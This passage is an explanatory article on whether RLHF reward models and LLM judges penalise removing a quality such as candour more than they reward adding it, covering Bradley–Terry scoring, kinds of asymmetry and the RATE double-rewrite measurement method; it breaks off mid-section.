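# Do learned preference models punish losing a virtue more than they reward gaining it?

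## How preferences become scores, and what is being asked

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It comes after the model has learned to predict text and then to imitate example answers. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, called a *reward model*, on their choices. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number for how good the response is. Developers use these scores to train the first model further. Many developers now also use an *LLM judge*, a general large language model that grades responses according to written instructions.

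Both kinds of scorer should give higher scores to responses with good qualities, such as honesty, tact or correctness. Removing one of these qualities from a response should therefore lower its score, and adding one should raise it. Few studies directly test whether the drop is larger than the rise.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a certain supplement cures insomnia. Two answers explain, in the same words, how people take it and what they hope it will do. The only difference is that one answer also says, "The evidence that it works is weak."

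### From choices to a reward model

Developers collect comparisons between answers because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people can usually tell which of two is better. Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparing answers is far easier than writing a good one from scratch.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA gathered one such dataset. Annotators read a prompt and two responses, rated each response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and several other dimensions, and then marked one as slightly better, better or much better than the other. They could reject both responses as invalid, but they could not declare a tie, because the researchers wanted them to look hard at small differences. An annotator who barely cared about the missing sentence in the insomnia pair would still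 have to pick a response. The researchers planned for three to five people to judge each pair. The annotators' raw agreement was moderate, at 0.489 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.878 after the researchers dropped outlying votes and pairs with no clear winner.

A vote also doesn't show why the annotator preferred a response. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey, give a real pair in which the user asks who the president of South Africa is. The losing response is just "Jacob Zuma". The winning one names Cyril Ramaphosa, then warns that political positions change and recommends checking a current source. The annotator may have liked the warning, or the correct name may have been enough, with the warning making no difference or even counting against the response. The insomnia pair avoids this problem because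 its responses differ in only one sentence.

To turn votes into scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating the strength of players from the results of their games. Christiano and colleagues brought a rule of this type into RLHF in 2017, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) recounts. Each response gets a score r, and the difference between two scores fixes the probability that a person prefers one response to the other:

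$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \text{sigmoid}(r(A) - r(B)), \qquad \text{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose a reward model gives the candid insomnia answer 2.0 and the other answer 1.0. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73 people in 100 would pick the candid answer. If the scores were equal, it would predict 50 in 100.

Fitting the reward model reverses this process, working from votes to scores. The developer takes a pretrained language model, replaces the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, and adjusts the whole network to make the recorded votes as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss to minimise is −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If the annotator chose the candid answer, the scores above give a loss of 0.31. If the annotator chose the other one, the loss is 1.31, and the correction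 to the network is larger. The formula always pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down with equal force. Any lopsidedness in a reward model of this kind must therefore come from the votes, the choice of pairs, or how the network generalises to new text.

Annotators often grade how strongly they prefer a response, but Lambert reports that the usual practice is to keep only which response they preferred. A large score difference therefore reflects how consistently people choose one kind of response over another, and not necessarily how much they care. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same set of human votes and averaged the score differences. In one pair, the user had asked for a singer's home address, and a refusal scored 9.16 points higher than a response that supplied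 it, which the formula converts to a preference probability above 99.9%. In another, two nearly identical questions about a user's running plans scored 0.003 points apart. For about a quarter of the pairs, the average was negative, meaning that the ten models together gave a higher score to the response the annotator had rejected. The researchers interpreted many of these as labelling errors.

### What a score leaves open

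Only differences between scores for the same prompt have meaning. If 100 is added to the scores of both insomnia answers, they become 102 and 101, but the difference is still 1 and the prediction is still 73%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that the added constant can vary from prompt to prompt without changing any predicted preference. Human votes on pairs of answers to the same question therefore cannot show whether an insomnia answer that scores 2.0 is better than a tax answer that scores 1.5.

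There are ways around this. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues also trained reward models to predict annotators' ratings of single responses, and a predicted helpfulness rating is meaningful by itself. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* argues for asking annotators to compare responses to different prompts, which would help put scores for those prompts on a common scale. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model uses neither method. Its zero does not mark an acceptable answer, so the scale has no natural point from which to measure gains and losses.

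### LLM judges

An LLM judge requires no fitting step. The developer gives a model plain-language instructions (be impartial, consider accuracy and depth, ignore length), the user's prompt and the material to be graded, and the model returns a verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of the practice. The judge either picked the better of two responses or scored a single response. GPT-4, then the strongest judge, agreed with human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. But when the researchers swapped the order of two very similar responses, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases, so they proposed asking twice, once in each order. Much of the appeal of LLM judges is their price. Lambert estimates that a single human comparison costs a dollar or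 more and an AI comparison less than a cent.

Whether the judge sees one response or two can change the result a good deal. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs that four open-weight judges had already decided and rewrote the losing response to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The rewrite reversed the verdict in about 35% of cases when the judges saw both responses side by side, but in only 9% when they scored each response separately from 1 to 7. Something similar could happen with candour. A judge that sees both insomnia answers can find the extra sentence by comparing them, while a judge that sees only the shorter answer has to notice on its own that something about the evidence is missing.

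The instructions can also make scores lopsided. Developers increasingly give judges a *rubric*, a list of criteria with a weight for each. Lambert reprints a template for science questions in which each merit adds 1 to 5 points and each "pitfall" subtracts 1 or 2. A rubric writer could list candour about the supplement as an essential merit worth 5 points, or list its omission as a pitfall worth −2. The judge would look for the same sentence either way, but including it would make a difference of 5 points in the first case and 2 in the second.

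### Training on the score

The model being trained is called the *policy*. In each round, the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model or judge scores them, and a learning algorithm changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The algorithms commonly compare each score with an average or expected score, so a response can become less probable merely because it is worse than the alternatives. Without a constraint, this process would train the policy to produce responses that the scorer mistakenly rates highly. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the *reference model*, and subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from the copy's. This distance is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, multiplied by a coefficient that sets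 the penalty's weight. Wang, Zheng and colleagues say the penalty preserves variety in the policy's answers and keeps them close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. The policy that best balances score against penalty has an exact formula, in which the difference between two responses' scores determines how far their relative odds shift from the reference model's.

### Does deletion cost more than insertion earns?

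If a reward model scores each answer separately, the loss and the gain are equal for the insomnia pair taken alone. Deleting the admission lowers the score from 2.0 to 1.0 and restoring it raises the score back to 2.0, so no experiment on that pair alone could find a difference.

The *removal loss* is the average fall in score from deleting the admission of weak evidence in a large set of answers that make one. The *addition gain* is the average rise from inserting an admission into a large set of answers that fail to make one. These averages can differ because they come from different answers. A careful answer may be built around its admission, so that the rest makes little sense without it, while an enthusiastic sales pitch may gain almost nothing from a caveat added at the end. The opposite could also happen. The caveat could improve the sales pitch a lot, while the careful answer hardly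 needs its admission because its whole tone already conveys doubt. Human psychology is another reason to expect a gap, because people often show *loss aversion*, weighing a loss more heavily than an equal gain, and reward models learn from people's votes.

The admission may not even earn any points. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, added "I'm not entirely sure" to the start of answers to factual and mathematical questions and scored them with five reward models, including the leader on a standard benchmark. All five scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. When the hedge preceded the correct answer, the models' accuracy at picking that answer over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found a similar penalty among LLM judges of that period, although human judges who saw such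 answers went by whether they were correct. Neither result settles the insomnia case, because doubting one's own answer differs from reporting that the research is thin. But if a scorer treats the two alike, the candid answer could lose points for the admission, even though it is the answer's best sentence.

The balance between penalty and reward matters because it can change what a model learns to do. This is easiest to see when a developer sets the numbers by hand. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trains models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p can expect p − λ(1 − p) from answering, which is better than the 0 for "I don't know" only when p exceeds λ/(1 + λ). That threshold is 50% when λ is 1 and about 99% when λ is 100, the value the paper suggests for medical diagnosis. When λ is 0, the model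 never has a reason to say "I don't know". The reward for a correct answer is the same in every case, but raising λ from 1 to 100 favours a model that mostly declines to answer over one that guesses.

A learned score may contain a ratio of this sort that nobody chose. For example, a scorer might deduct heavily when an answer about insomnia overstates the evidence, but add little for anything beyond a bare caveat. Training on it would probably put a caveat into nearly every answer but do little to encourage an account of which trials were small or badly run. A scorer with mild deductions and large rewards for a good account of the evidence might make the best answers fuller, but also produce more confident ones that skip the evidence. The effect would depend heavily on how the policy behaves at the start of training. If it already admits that evidence is weak, the removal loss keeps that admission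 in place, but if it seldom does, the addition gain has to introduce it.

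## What an asymmetry between losing and gaining could mean

In the insomnia pair, deleting the admission lowers the score by exactly as much as inserting it raises it, because both changes equal r(with) − r(without), the score with the admission minus the score without it. This holds whether candour affects the score a lot, a little or not at all. A finding that a scorer penalises the loss more than it rewards the gain must therefore come from comparing something other than the same two texts in both directions.

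The equality rests on four premises:

1. **One number.** The score depends only on the prompt and the response, and not on an earlier draft or a rival answer.
2. **One step.** Removal and addition run between the same two levels of the quality.
3. **One feature.** Whatever comes out in the removal goes back in with the addition.
4. **One set of pairs.** The average loss and the average gain cover the same prompts and responses.

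Dropping each premise gives a different kind of asymmetry.

| Kind of asymmetry | The comparison behind it | Premise it drops | Possible with one number per response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different cases | Removing a quality from responses that have it, against adding it to other responses that lack it | One set of pairs | Yes |
| Saturation | A step down from a middle level, against a step up from the same level | One step | Yes |
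| Reference dependence | The same change between two texts, starting from either end | One number | No |
| Negativity bias | Adding a fault to a neutral response, against adding a merit to it | One feature | Yes |

The claim that a reward model "hates losing honesty more than it likes gaining it" sounds like reference dependence, the only one of the four an ordinary reward model cannot have.

### Different cases

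Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, which measures how qualities affect scores by having a language model rewrite responses, define the removal loss and the addition gain exactly. Let x be a prompt, y₁ a response with the quality and y₀ the same response without it. Then

$$\text{removal loss} = E[\,r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_0) \mid \text{the original response has the quality}\,]$$

$$\text{addition gain} = E[\,r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_0) \mid \text{the original response lacks the quality}\,]$$

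where E is an average over the sample. The expression inside the brackets is identical, and only the condition after the bar differs. Each original response exists in one version, and somebody has to write the other. Statisticians call the two averages the effect on the treated (ATT) and the effect on the untreated (ATU). The names fit medicine, where the patients who take a drug may be the ones it helps most.

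Suppose a reward model scores medical answers at −1.0 without candour about uncertainty and 2.0 with it. For recipes, where candour matters little, the scores are 1.0 and 1.2. Suppose also that every medical answer in the sample is already candid and no recipe is. A researcher can then remove candour only from medical answers, which lowers their score by 3.0, and add it only to recipes, which raises theirs by 0.2. The removal loss is fifteen times the addition gain, although the reward model has no reference point and no record of earlier versions of an answer. If instead the recipes were candid and the medical answers were not, the removal loss would be 0.2 and the addition gain 3.0 under the same reward model.

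Most real samples would be mixed. Suppose candour is worth 3.0 points in a medical answer and 0.2 in a recipe, and a sample has 100 of each, with 80 of the medical answers and 20 of the recipes candid. The average loss from removing candour is (80 × 3.0 + 20 × 0.2)/100, or 2.44, and the average gain from adding it is (20 × 3.0 + 80 × 0.2)/100, or 0.76. If half of each group were candid, both averages would be 1.6. The gap depends on whether candour appears where it matters most. Competent writers tend to put it there, so we should expect good writing to show a larger removal loss than addition gain even when the scorer is perfectly even-handed.

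Bradley–Terry scores for different prompts are not comparable, so it means nothing that the bare recipe scores 1.0 and the bare medical answer −1.0. Scores for the same prompt can be compared. The candid medical answer scores 3.0 higher than the bare one, which predicts that 95 people in 100 would prefer it. The candid recipe scores only 0.2 higher than the bare one, which predicts 55 in 100. Real effects could differ in sign as well as size. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that people may prefer a cautious answer where safety is at stake and dislike one in casual conversation.

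Reber and colleagues say there is no reason to expect the two averages to agree, and the medical and recipe answers show why. They add that human preferences are often asymmetric, citing Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, the psychologists who introduced loss aversion, and suggest that reward models may be asymmetric too. This conflates loss aversion with differences between cases. Their reward function takes only a prompt and a response, not an earlier version of the response, so a gap between its removal loss and its addition gain must come from differences between the cases. Loss aversion among the annotators could make some score differences larger than others, but it couldn't make the size of any one difference depend on the direction of the edit.

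### Saturation

Many qualities come in more than two amounts. An answer about the insomnia supplement could ignore the evidence, call it weak, or explain that the trials were small and short. From the middle answer, losing candour leads to the first answer and gaining it leads to the third. If the score flattens as candour increases, the loss lowers the score more than the gain raises it. Each step still changes the score by the same amount in either direction.

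Whether the score flattens depends partly on the scale. A Bradley–Terry score measures how consistently people prefer an answer, so it can keep rising after the benefit to the reader has levelled off. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of two answers that people prefer to a reference answer 99% and 99.9% of the time. If the reference answer is already good, a reader would see little difference between the two. Yet their scores differ by 2.3 points, as much as the scores of two answers that beat the reference 50% and 91% of the time. Training on these scores with a KL penalty weight of 1 would multiply the odds of the slightly better answer relative to the other by about ten.

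Their remedy is to transform the score before training:

$$u = \log \text{sigmoid}(r - r_{\text{ref}})$$

r_ref is the score of an answer that is good enough for the prompt. For harmlessness, they set it using variations on "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses to each prompt and estimated the score that 85% of responses fall below. The transformed score rises almost linearly well below r_ref and is nearly flat well above it. Compared with an answer at r_ref, one that scores three points lower loses 2.36 transformed points, while one that scores three points higher gains only 0.64. For the two very good answers, the transformation shrinks the tenfold increase in relative odds to a factor of 1.01.

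Because r_ref is fixed for each prompt, a given answer gets the same transformed score whatever draft came before it. The score changes from deleting the admission and restoring it therefore still cancel out, even though the formula resembles loss aversion in weighing a shortfall from the reference value more heavily than a surplus. The transformation also leaves every ranking of responses to the same prompt unchanged. Two scorers can therefore rank every pair of answers the same way but differ on whether a loss outweighs a gain, because they use different scales. An LLM judge that grades from 1 to 7 already flattens scores somewhat, since an answer that scores 7 can only lose points.

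### Reference dependence

Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, proposed that people value outcomes as gains and losses and not as final states. Someone who expected a bonus of $1,000 and gets $500 has more money than before, but may experience the outcome as a loss. The theory's value function, as Tversky and Kahneman (1992) wrote it in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, is

$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{\alpha} & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ -\lambda(-x)^{\beta} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

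where x is the change from the reference point. The coefficient λ measures loss aversion, and any value above 1 makes a loss weigh more than an equal gain when α and β are equal. The exponents α and β set how quickly sensitivity fades as the change grows. With their median estimates, 2.25 for λ and 0.88 for both exponents, a gain of $100 has a value of about 58 and a loss of $100 a value of about −130.

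Suppose candour in the insomnia answer counts as one unit. For a reader whose reference point is the candid answer, the bare answer is a loss of one unit, which has a value of −2.25. For a reader whose reference point is the bare answer, the candid answer is a gain of one unit, which has a value of 1. If an editor deletes the admission and then restores it, and the reader's reference point moves each time, the two values add up to −1.25 even though the final text is the same as the original. If each response has a single score, the two changes always add up to zero.

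In this formula λ describes only reference dependence, not the other three kinds of asymmetry. The exponents describe something like saturation for gains, where each further improvement counts for less, but not for losses. Under prospect theory each further loss also counts for less, whereas on a score that flattens towards the top, each further step down lowers the score by at least as much as the one before. The theory does not cover the "different cases" kind at all, and negativity bias does not require a change from an earlier state.

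A scorer can depend on a reference point only if it receives one. An ordinary reward model receives a prompt and a response, and the prompt can include earlier turns of a conversation. If a user got a candid draft and then asked for a shorter version, the draft would be part of the prompt, and the reward model could score a bare answer lower than it would after a bare draft. The identity would still hold within each conversation, because each is a separate prompt with its own scores. The reference effect would appear when comparing the two conversations.

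Comparing two answers can also set a reference point. Tversky and Kahneman (1991), in *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice*, extended the theory to choices without risk and assumed that "losses and disadvantages" weigh more than "gains and advantages". An annotator who reads the candid insomnia answer first might see the bare one as missing something, while one who reads the bare answer first might see the admission as an extra. This is plausible because people often form preferences on the spot from context, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They note, for example, that people choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate.

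The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent this effect. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* states the assumption that every response to a prompt has one fixed value, to which each annotator adds a personal bias. The bias can depend on the prompt, the annotator and the response, but not on the response it is compared with. Suppose annotators prefer the candid answer 90% of the time when they read it first and 65% of the time when they read it second. If the order is random, the reward model trains on votes that favour candour 77.5% of the time, and it learns a score difference of 1.24. It would have learned only 0.62 from the votes where the candid answer came second, so the annotators' loss aversion has increased the reward for candour. But the score changes by the same 1.24 whether candour is deleted or inserted.

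Comparisons can also fail to fit any single set of scores. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives an exact test, which converts each preference into log odds (the logarithm of the odds that people choose one response over the other) and adds these up around a closed loop of responses. One score per response can reproduce the preferences if and only if every loop sums to zero. For example, if 73% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, each preference has log odds of about 1, so A must beat C with log odds of about 2, or 88% of the time. If A beats C only 73% of the time, no scores fit. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) illustrates the extreme case with people who prefer apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples. Reference effects could produce a nonzero sum, but so could annotators who attend to different features in different pairs. The test also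 can't rule out bias, since a consistent preference for familiar formats would give a sum of zero.

An LLM judge can be given both the original and the revised version of an answer. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), which catalogues twelve judge biases, illustrates one with an original answer that scores 6 and a refined version that scores 7 alone but 8 when the judge is also given the original. If a judge behaves this way, one text has two scores, which breaks the premise that each text has only one. The example doesn't show loss aversion, because it includes only an improvement. A test of loss aversion needs four scores, with the candid answer and the bare answer each scored alone and after the other. A loss-averse judge would lower the bare answer's score after the candid one by more than it would raise the candid answer's score after the bare one.

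Context can also move scores in the opposite direction from what we would expect if judges rewarded gains over a reference point. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight judges score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, they told the judge that the text was a revision and that an earlier evaluation had given it a certain score, which they drew at random from below 4. Seven of the eight judges then scored the identical text lower on average than they did without this information, by up to 0.71 points. The texts were of moderate to good quality, so most should have looked like an improvement on the stated score, and a judge that rewarded gains would have scored them higher. The result looks more like anchoring, in which estimates shift towards a number seen earlier. Because all the earlier scores were below the acceptance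 threshold, the experiment cannot show how the judges would score a text that had got worse.

Side-by-side verdicts can also differ from separate scores simply because the model must pick a winner even when it scores the answers almost equally. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the mean gap between GPT-4o-mini's scores for paired answers was 0.19 on a ten-point scale, and neither set of answers scored significantly higher overall. The model still picked winners when it had to choose, but its choices were often unstable on repeated trials. This kind of difference between verdicts and scores can arise without a reference point.

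### Negativity bias

Negativity bias means giving bad features more weight than good ones, whether or not anything has changed. Suppose a neutral insomnia answer describes the supplement and makes no claim about the evidence. Adding the true sentence "The evidence that it works is weak" might raise its score by 1, while adding the false sentence "Trials have proved that it works" instead might lower it by 3. A scorer that gives each answer a single number can show this bias. Deleting the false sentence would restore the 3 points, and deleting the true one would remove the 1 point, so the identity holds for each sentence separately.

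It is hard to tell whether a false claim is as bad as a true one is good. In *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion*, Rozin and Royzman (2001) use the term "negative potency" for a bad event having more force than an equally large good one, and they class loss aversion as an instance of it. They point out that showing negative potency usually requires a common measure, such as money, by which losing $100 and winning $100 are the same size. Sentences in a chatbot's answer have no such measure. If a fault lowers the score three times as much as a merit raises it, the preference model may be biased, or the researcher may have chosen a serious fault and a minor merit.

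Testing for what they call "negativity dominance" avoids some of this trouble. Negativity dominance means that a good and a bad thing together seem worse than the sum of their separate values. Suppose losing $100 feels as bad as winning $150 feels good. If losing $100 and winning $150 together still feels bad, the loss has dominated. A researcher could apply the same test to a reward model by finding a merit that adds 1 point to a neutral answer and a fault that subtracts 1. If the effects simply add up, an answer with both should score the same as the neutral one, and a score well below that would suggest dominance. The merit and the fault don't have to be equally important by any outside standard, as long as each changes this model's score by the same amount. The result still depends on the scale, because a nonlinear transformation of the scores can change whether the two effects add up.

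Rozin and Royzman describe two further forms of negativity bias. As events approach, bad ones can grow worse faster than good ones grow better, and people can make finer distinctions among bad things than among good ones. Rozin and Royzman don't claim that the bias is universal, and they acknowledge a large literature on positive biases. LLM judges may have a similar bias. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) found that seven judges marked answers down for unfavourable surface cues but gave almost no credit for favourable ones. Surface cues are not virtues, so this is only indirect evidence about candour or tact.

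### Lies, jokes and humility

If a preference model gives each answer a single score, inserting a lie lowers the score by exactly as much as correcting that same lie raises it. This can seem wrong because not lying is mandatory: nobody praises a chatbot merely for not lying, while a single lie can ruin a good answer. But that intuition compares inserting a lie with leaving a truthful answer unchanged, which earns no extra points because nothing was edited.

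The intuition reflects real asymmetries of other kinds. Once an answer contains no lies, it cannot contain fewer, so the score for this quality can only fall, which is the most abrupt form of saturation. The removal loss and the addition gain would probably also be averaged over different answers, the loss over the great majority that are truthful and the gain over the few that lie. A researcher who removes truthfulness also has to choose a lie, and the size of the removal loss depends on that choice. Claiming that the supplement "helps many people" might lower the score only a little, while claiming that it can replace a prescribed drug might lower it a great deal.

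A developer can make a quality mandatory by changing how scores are combined. If one reward model scores helpfulness and another scores honesty, adding their raw scores lets excellence in one make up for failure in the other. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues compare a response that beats the good-enough answer 90% of the time on each of two qualities with a response that does so 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Their raw scores add up to the same total. Adding the transformed scores instead corresponds to the probability that a response is good on both qualities, provided the two judgements are independent. That probability is 0.81 for the balanced response and about 0.45 for the lopsided one, so training would favour the balanced response by a factor of 1.8. Helpfulness would then rarely offset a lie, although deleting the lie would still restore all the score lost to it.

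Wit is optional, so an answer without a joke has no fault and is the natural neutral point. A joke is a merit where it works, but jokes appear mostly where they suit the occasion. Deleting one from a birthday toast might lower the score by 2 points, while adding one to a letter of condolence might lower it by 4. In a sample of witty toasts and plain condolences, the removal loss would be 2 and the addition gain −4. A researcher could easily report that the scorer penalizes lost wit and doesn't reward new wit, when the scores only reflect that jokes don't suit letters of condolence.

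Some prompts have no sensible response with the quality. Reber and colleagues met this problem when they asked a language model to change the sentiment of responses that had none. After two rewrites, a neutral question about whether the user wanted clothes folded to the same size had become a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". They checked for such cases by reading the rewrites and used only datasets in which the attribute made sense throughout. The same check would rule out adding a joke to an answer about the dose of a medicine.

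Humility can be overdone. An answer about insomnia can ignore its own limits, state them once, or apologise for them in every sentence, and a sensible score would be highest for the second version. Adding humility to that version would lower its score, as would removing it, whereas under saturation adding more would still help a little. If a researcher defines the quality as "more humility", the addition gain can be negative for answers that already have enough. If the quality is "fitting humility", the first and third versions both lack it, and adding it means inserting a caveat into the first and deleting several from the third. An average over both would mix two opposite edits. For humility, a separate measurement at each level would be clearer than a single removal loss and a single addition gain.

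The amount of humility that scores highest may also differ from the amount the reader prefers. According to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), an LLM judge may score "The answer is definitely X" above an answer that calls X likely and mentions an alternative, even when the less certain answer is more accurate. A rubric that rewards appropriate hedging can partly correct this. Without that correction, deleting a justified caveat could raise the score and inserting one could lower it, as happened with the opening hedges that Fein and colleagues tested on reward models. The removal loss and the addition gain would then both be negative, and a larger removal loss would mean only that the scorer penalised humility less in answers that already had it.

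## How to measure adding and removing fairly

A researcher has to produce a second version of each response, with the virtue added or removed. If that version is poorly made, it can create a false gap between the penalty for losing the virtue and the reward for gaining it, or hide or reverse a real one.

### Comparing average scores

The cheapest method uses no second version at all. The researcher labels each response as having the quality or lacking it, averages the scores in each group and subtracts. Reber and colleagues call this the naive method. It gives a single number, so it can't distinguish a removal loss from an addition gain, and the number also includes every other difference between the two groups:

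$$\text{naive difference} = \text{removal loss} + \big(E[\,r(x,y_0) \mid \text{has the quality}\,] - E[\,r(x,y_0) \mid \text{lacks it}\,]\big)$$

The part in brackets compares how the two groups would score if no response had the quality. For the earlier sample of candid medical answers and bare recipes, the naive difference is 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0. This matches neither the removal loss of 3.0 nor the addition gain of 0.2, because medical answers without candour would score two points below the recipes. The naive difference is also arbitrary, since Bradley–Terry scores have no common scale across prompts. Adding 5 to every recipe score would change the difference to −4.0.

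Reber and colleagues demonstrated the problem on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for helpfulness, complexity and other qualities. They drew a series of samples of about 5,150 responses each. Half of the helpful responses in the first sample were complex. In the last sample, all the helpful responses were complex and all the unhelpful ones were simple. The naive estimate of how much helpfulness raised the reward model's score grew from sample to sample, although the model never changed. Estimates based on rewriting stayed nearly constant.

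### How one rewrite creates a false gap

The obvious fix is to ask a language model to write the missing version, changing only the quality being tested. Both versions then answer the same prompt, so any constant that the prompt adds to the scores cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

Unfortunately, language models rarely change only what the instruction mentions. GPT-4o, the editor in Reber and colleagues' experiments, almost always corrected typos as well. Suppose the quality is worth t points and any rewrite, in either direction, adds polish worth e points. Let s be the score of an unpolished response without the quality. Then

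$$\text{measured removal loss} = (s+t) - (s+e) = t-e$$

$$\text{measured addition gain} = (s+t+e) - s = t+e$$

The measured gain exceeds the measured loss by 2e, and the editor causes the whole gap. In the insomnia pair, t is 1.0. If the editor's polish adds 0.3 to the score, the measured loss from removal is 0.7 and the measured gain from addition is 1.3, so the reward model seems to reward new candour almost twice as much as it penalises lost candour. If the editor's style lowers the score, e is negative and the loss looks larger than the gain.

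Polish can also reverse a real difference. If the true loss from removal is 1.2 and the true gain from addition is 0.8, the same 0.3 boost from polish would lead the researcher to measure a loss of 0.9 and a gain of 1.1.

Eight answers printed by Reber and colleagues show the expected pattern. They come from ELI5, a collection of simple explanations written by forum users, and were scored by the reward model ArmoRM. GPT-4o lengthened the four short answers and shortened the four long ones. Lengthening raised the score by 0.029 on average, while shortening lowered it by only 0.009. Most of the apparent reward for lengthening disappeared when GPT-4o had rewritten both texts in each comparison, with the average gain falling to 0.004 and the average loss to roughly zero. Eight answers are far too few to show how ArmoRM treats length in general.

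### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues' method, called RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), gives both texts that polish deliberately. For a response that has the quality, the steps are:

1. Ask the editor to remove the quality.
2. Ask the editor to put it back into the rewritten text.
3. Score both rewrites and subtract the first score from the second.

For a response that lacks the quality, the editor adds it and then removes it, and the researcher subtracts the second rewrite's score from the first's. Neither calculation uses the original response's score. The original only provides the starting text and determines which average the result belongs to.

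Write y⁻ for a response after the editor removes the quality and y⁻⁺ for the same text after the editor restores it. Similarly, y⁺ has the quality added, and y⁺⁻ has it added and then removed. The estimators are

$$\widehat{\text{removal loss}} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{\text{has it}} \big[r(x,y^{-+}) - r(x,y^{-})\big]$$

$$\widehat{\text{addition gain}} = \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{\text{lacks it}} \big[r(x,y^{+}) - r(x,y^{+-})\big]$$

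where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of originals with and without the quality. In the insomnia pair, the editor's version without the admission scores 1.3 and its version with the admission restored scores 2.3. The difference is 1.0, the true value. Starting from the bare answer also gives 2.3 − 1.3.

The method assumes first that the editor's side effects come from the same distribution whichever way it edits. GPT-4o may make different changes each time, but it must be as likely to fix typos when adding candour as when removing it. The method also assumes that side effects add to the score independently, so that correcting a typo raises the score by the same amount in a candid answer as in one without candour. Under these assumptions, the side effects in the two rewrites have the same expected value and cancel. Reber and colleagues prove that both estimators are then correct on average and that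 their error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size.

RATE estimates an average effect over many responses. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) instead takes individual comparisons and looks for edits that would change which response the reward model scores higher.

### Two tests with a known answer

Nobody knows the true value of candour to a reward model, so Reber and colleagues tested RATE on effects that should be zero.

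In the first test, the "quality" was starting with a vowel. The researchers put typos into IMDB film reviews that started with a vowel and left the others clean. The reward model FsfairX then scored the reviews. Typos should lower its scores and the first letter should not affect them, so the true effect of the vowel should be near zero at every level of typos. As the researchers added typos, the naive and single-rewrite estimates moved further below zero, while RATE's stayed close to it.

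One review that started with a vowel and had typos in 30% of its words scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. A second rewrite restored the vowel and also scored −5.6. The single-rewrite method would record a removal loss of −2.0, as if the vowel had lowered the score by two points. RATE compares the two rewrites and records zero. A clean review that started with a consonant scored −5.2 both before and after GPT-4o gave it an opening vowel, so its single-rewrite addition gain was zero. Together, the single-rewrite results would suggest a two-point asymmetry between removing and adding a feature with no value, because only the first review had typos to fix.

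The second test replaced the reward model with a classifier that detects whether a text is positive, and measured how much length affected the classifier's output. Length should have very little effect. The samples ranged from one in which positive and negative reviews were equally likely to be long to one in which every positive review was long and every negative one short. As length and positivity became more closely linked, the naive estimate rose steeply. The single-rewrite estimate stayed near zero but became increasingly negative, and RATE's estimate remained near zero throughout.

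These results support RATE as a measure of the overall average effect, which is the average of the removal loss and the addition gain, weighted by the number of responses behind each. They are weaker evidence that RATE correctly measures the gap between the two. If one estimate is too high by 0.3 and the other too low by 0.3, the errors cancel in a balanced sample and the overall average is still correct. The classifier test used balanced samples of long and short reviews, so it could have missed such errors.

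### What happens when RATE's assumptions fail

An editor might have different side effects when it inserts a quality than when it deletes one. Suppose GPT-4o adds polish that raises the reward by 0.5 whenever it inserts candour and by 0.2 whenever it deletes it. RATE calculates both the removal loss and the addition gain by subtracting the reward for a text with candour deleted from the reward for a text with candour inserted, so both are too high by 0.3. The reward model then appears to value candour more than it does, but there is no false gap between the loss and the gain.

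Polish that accumulates does create one. If the second rewrite improves the text by a further 0.2, the estimates become

$$\widehat{\text{removal loss}} = t+0.2, \qquad \widehat{\text{addition gain}} = t-0.2$$

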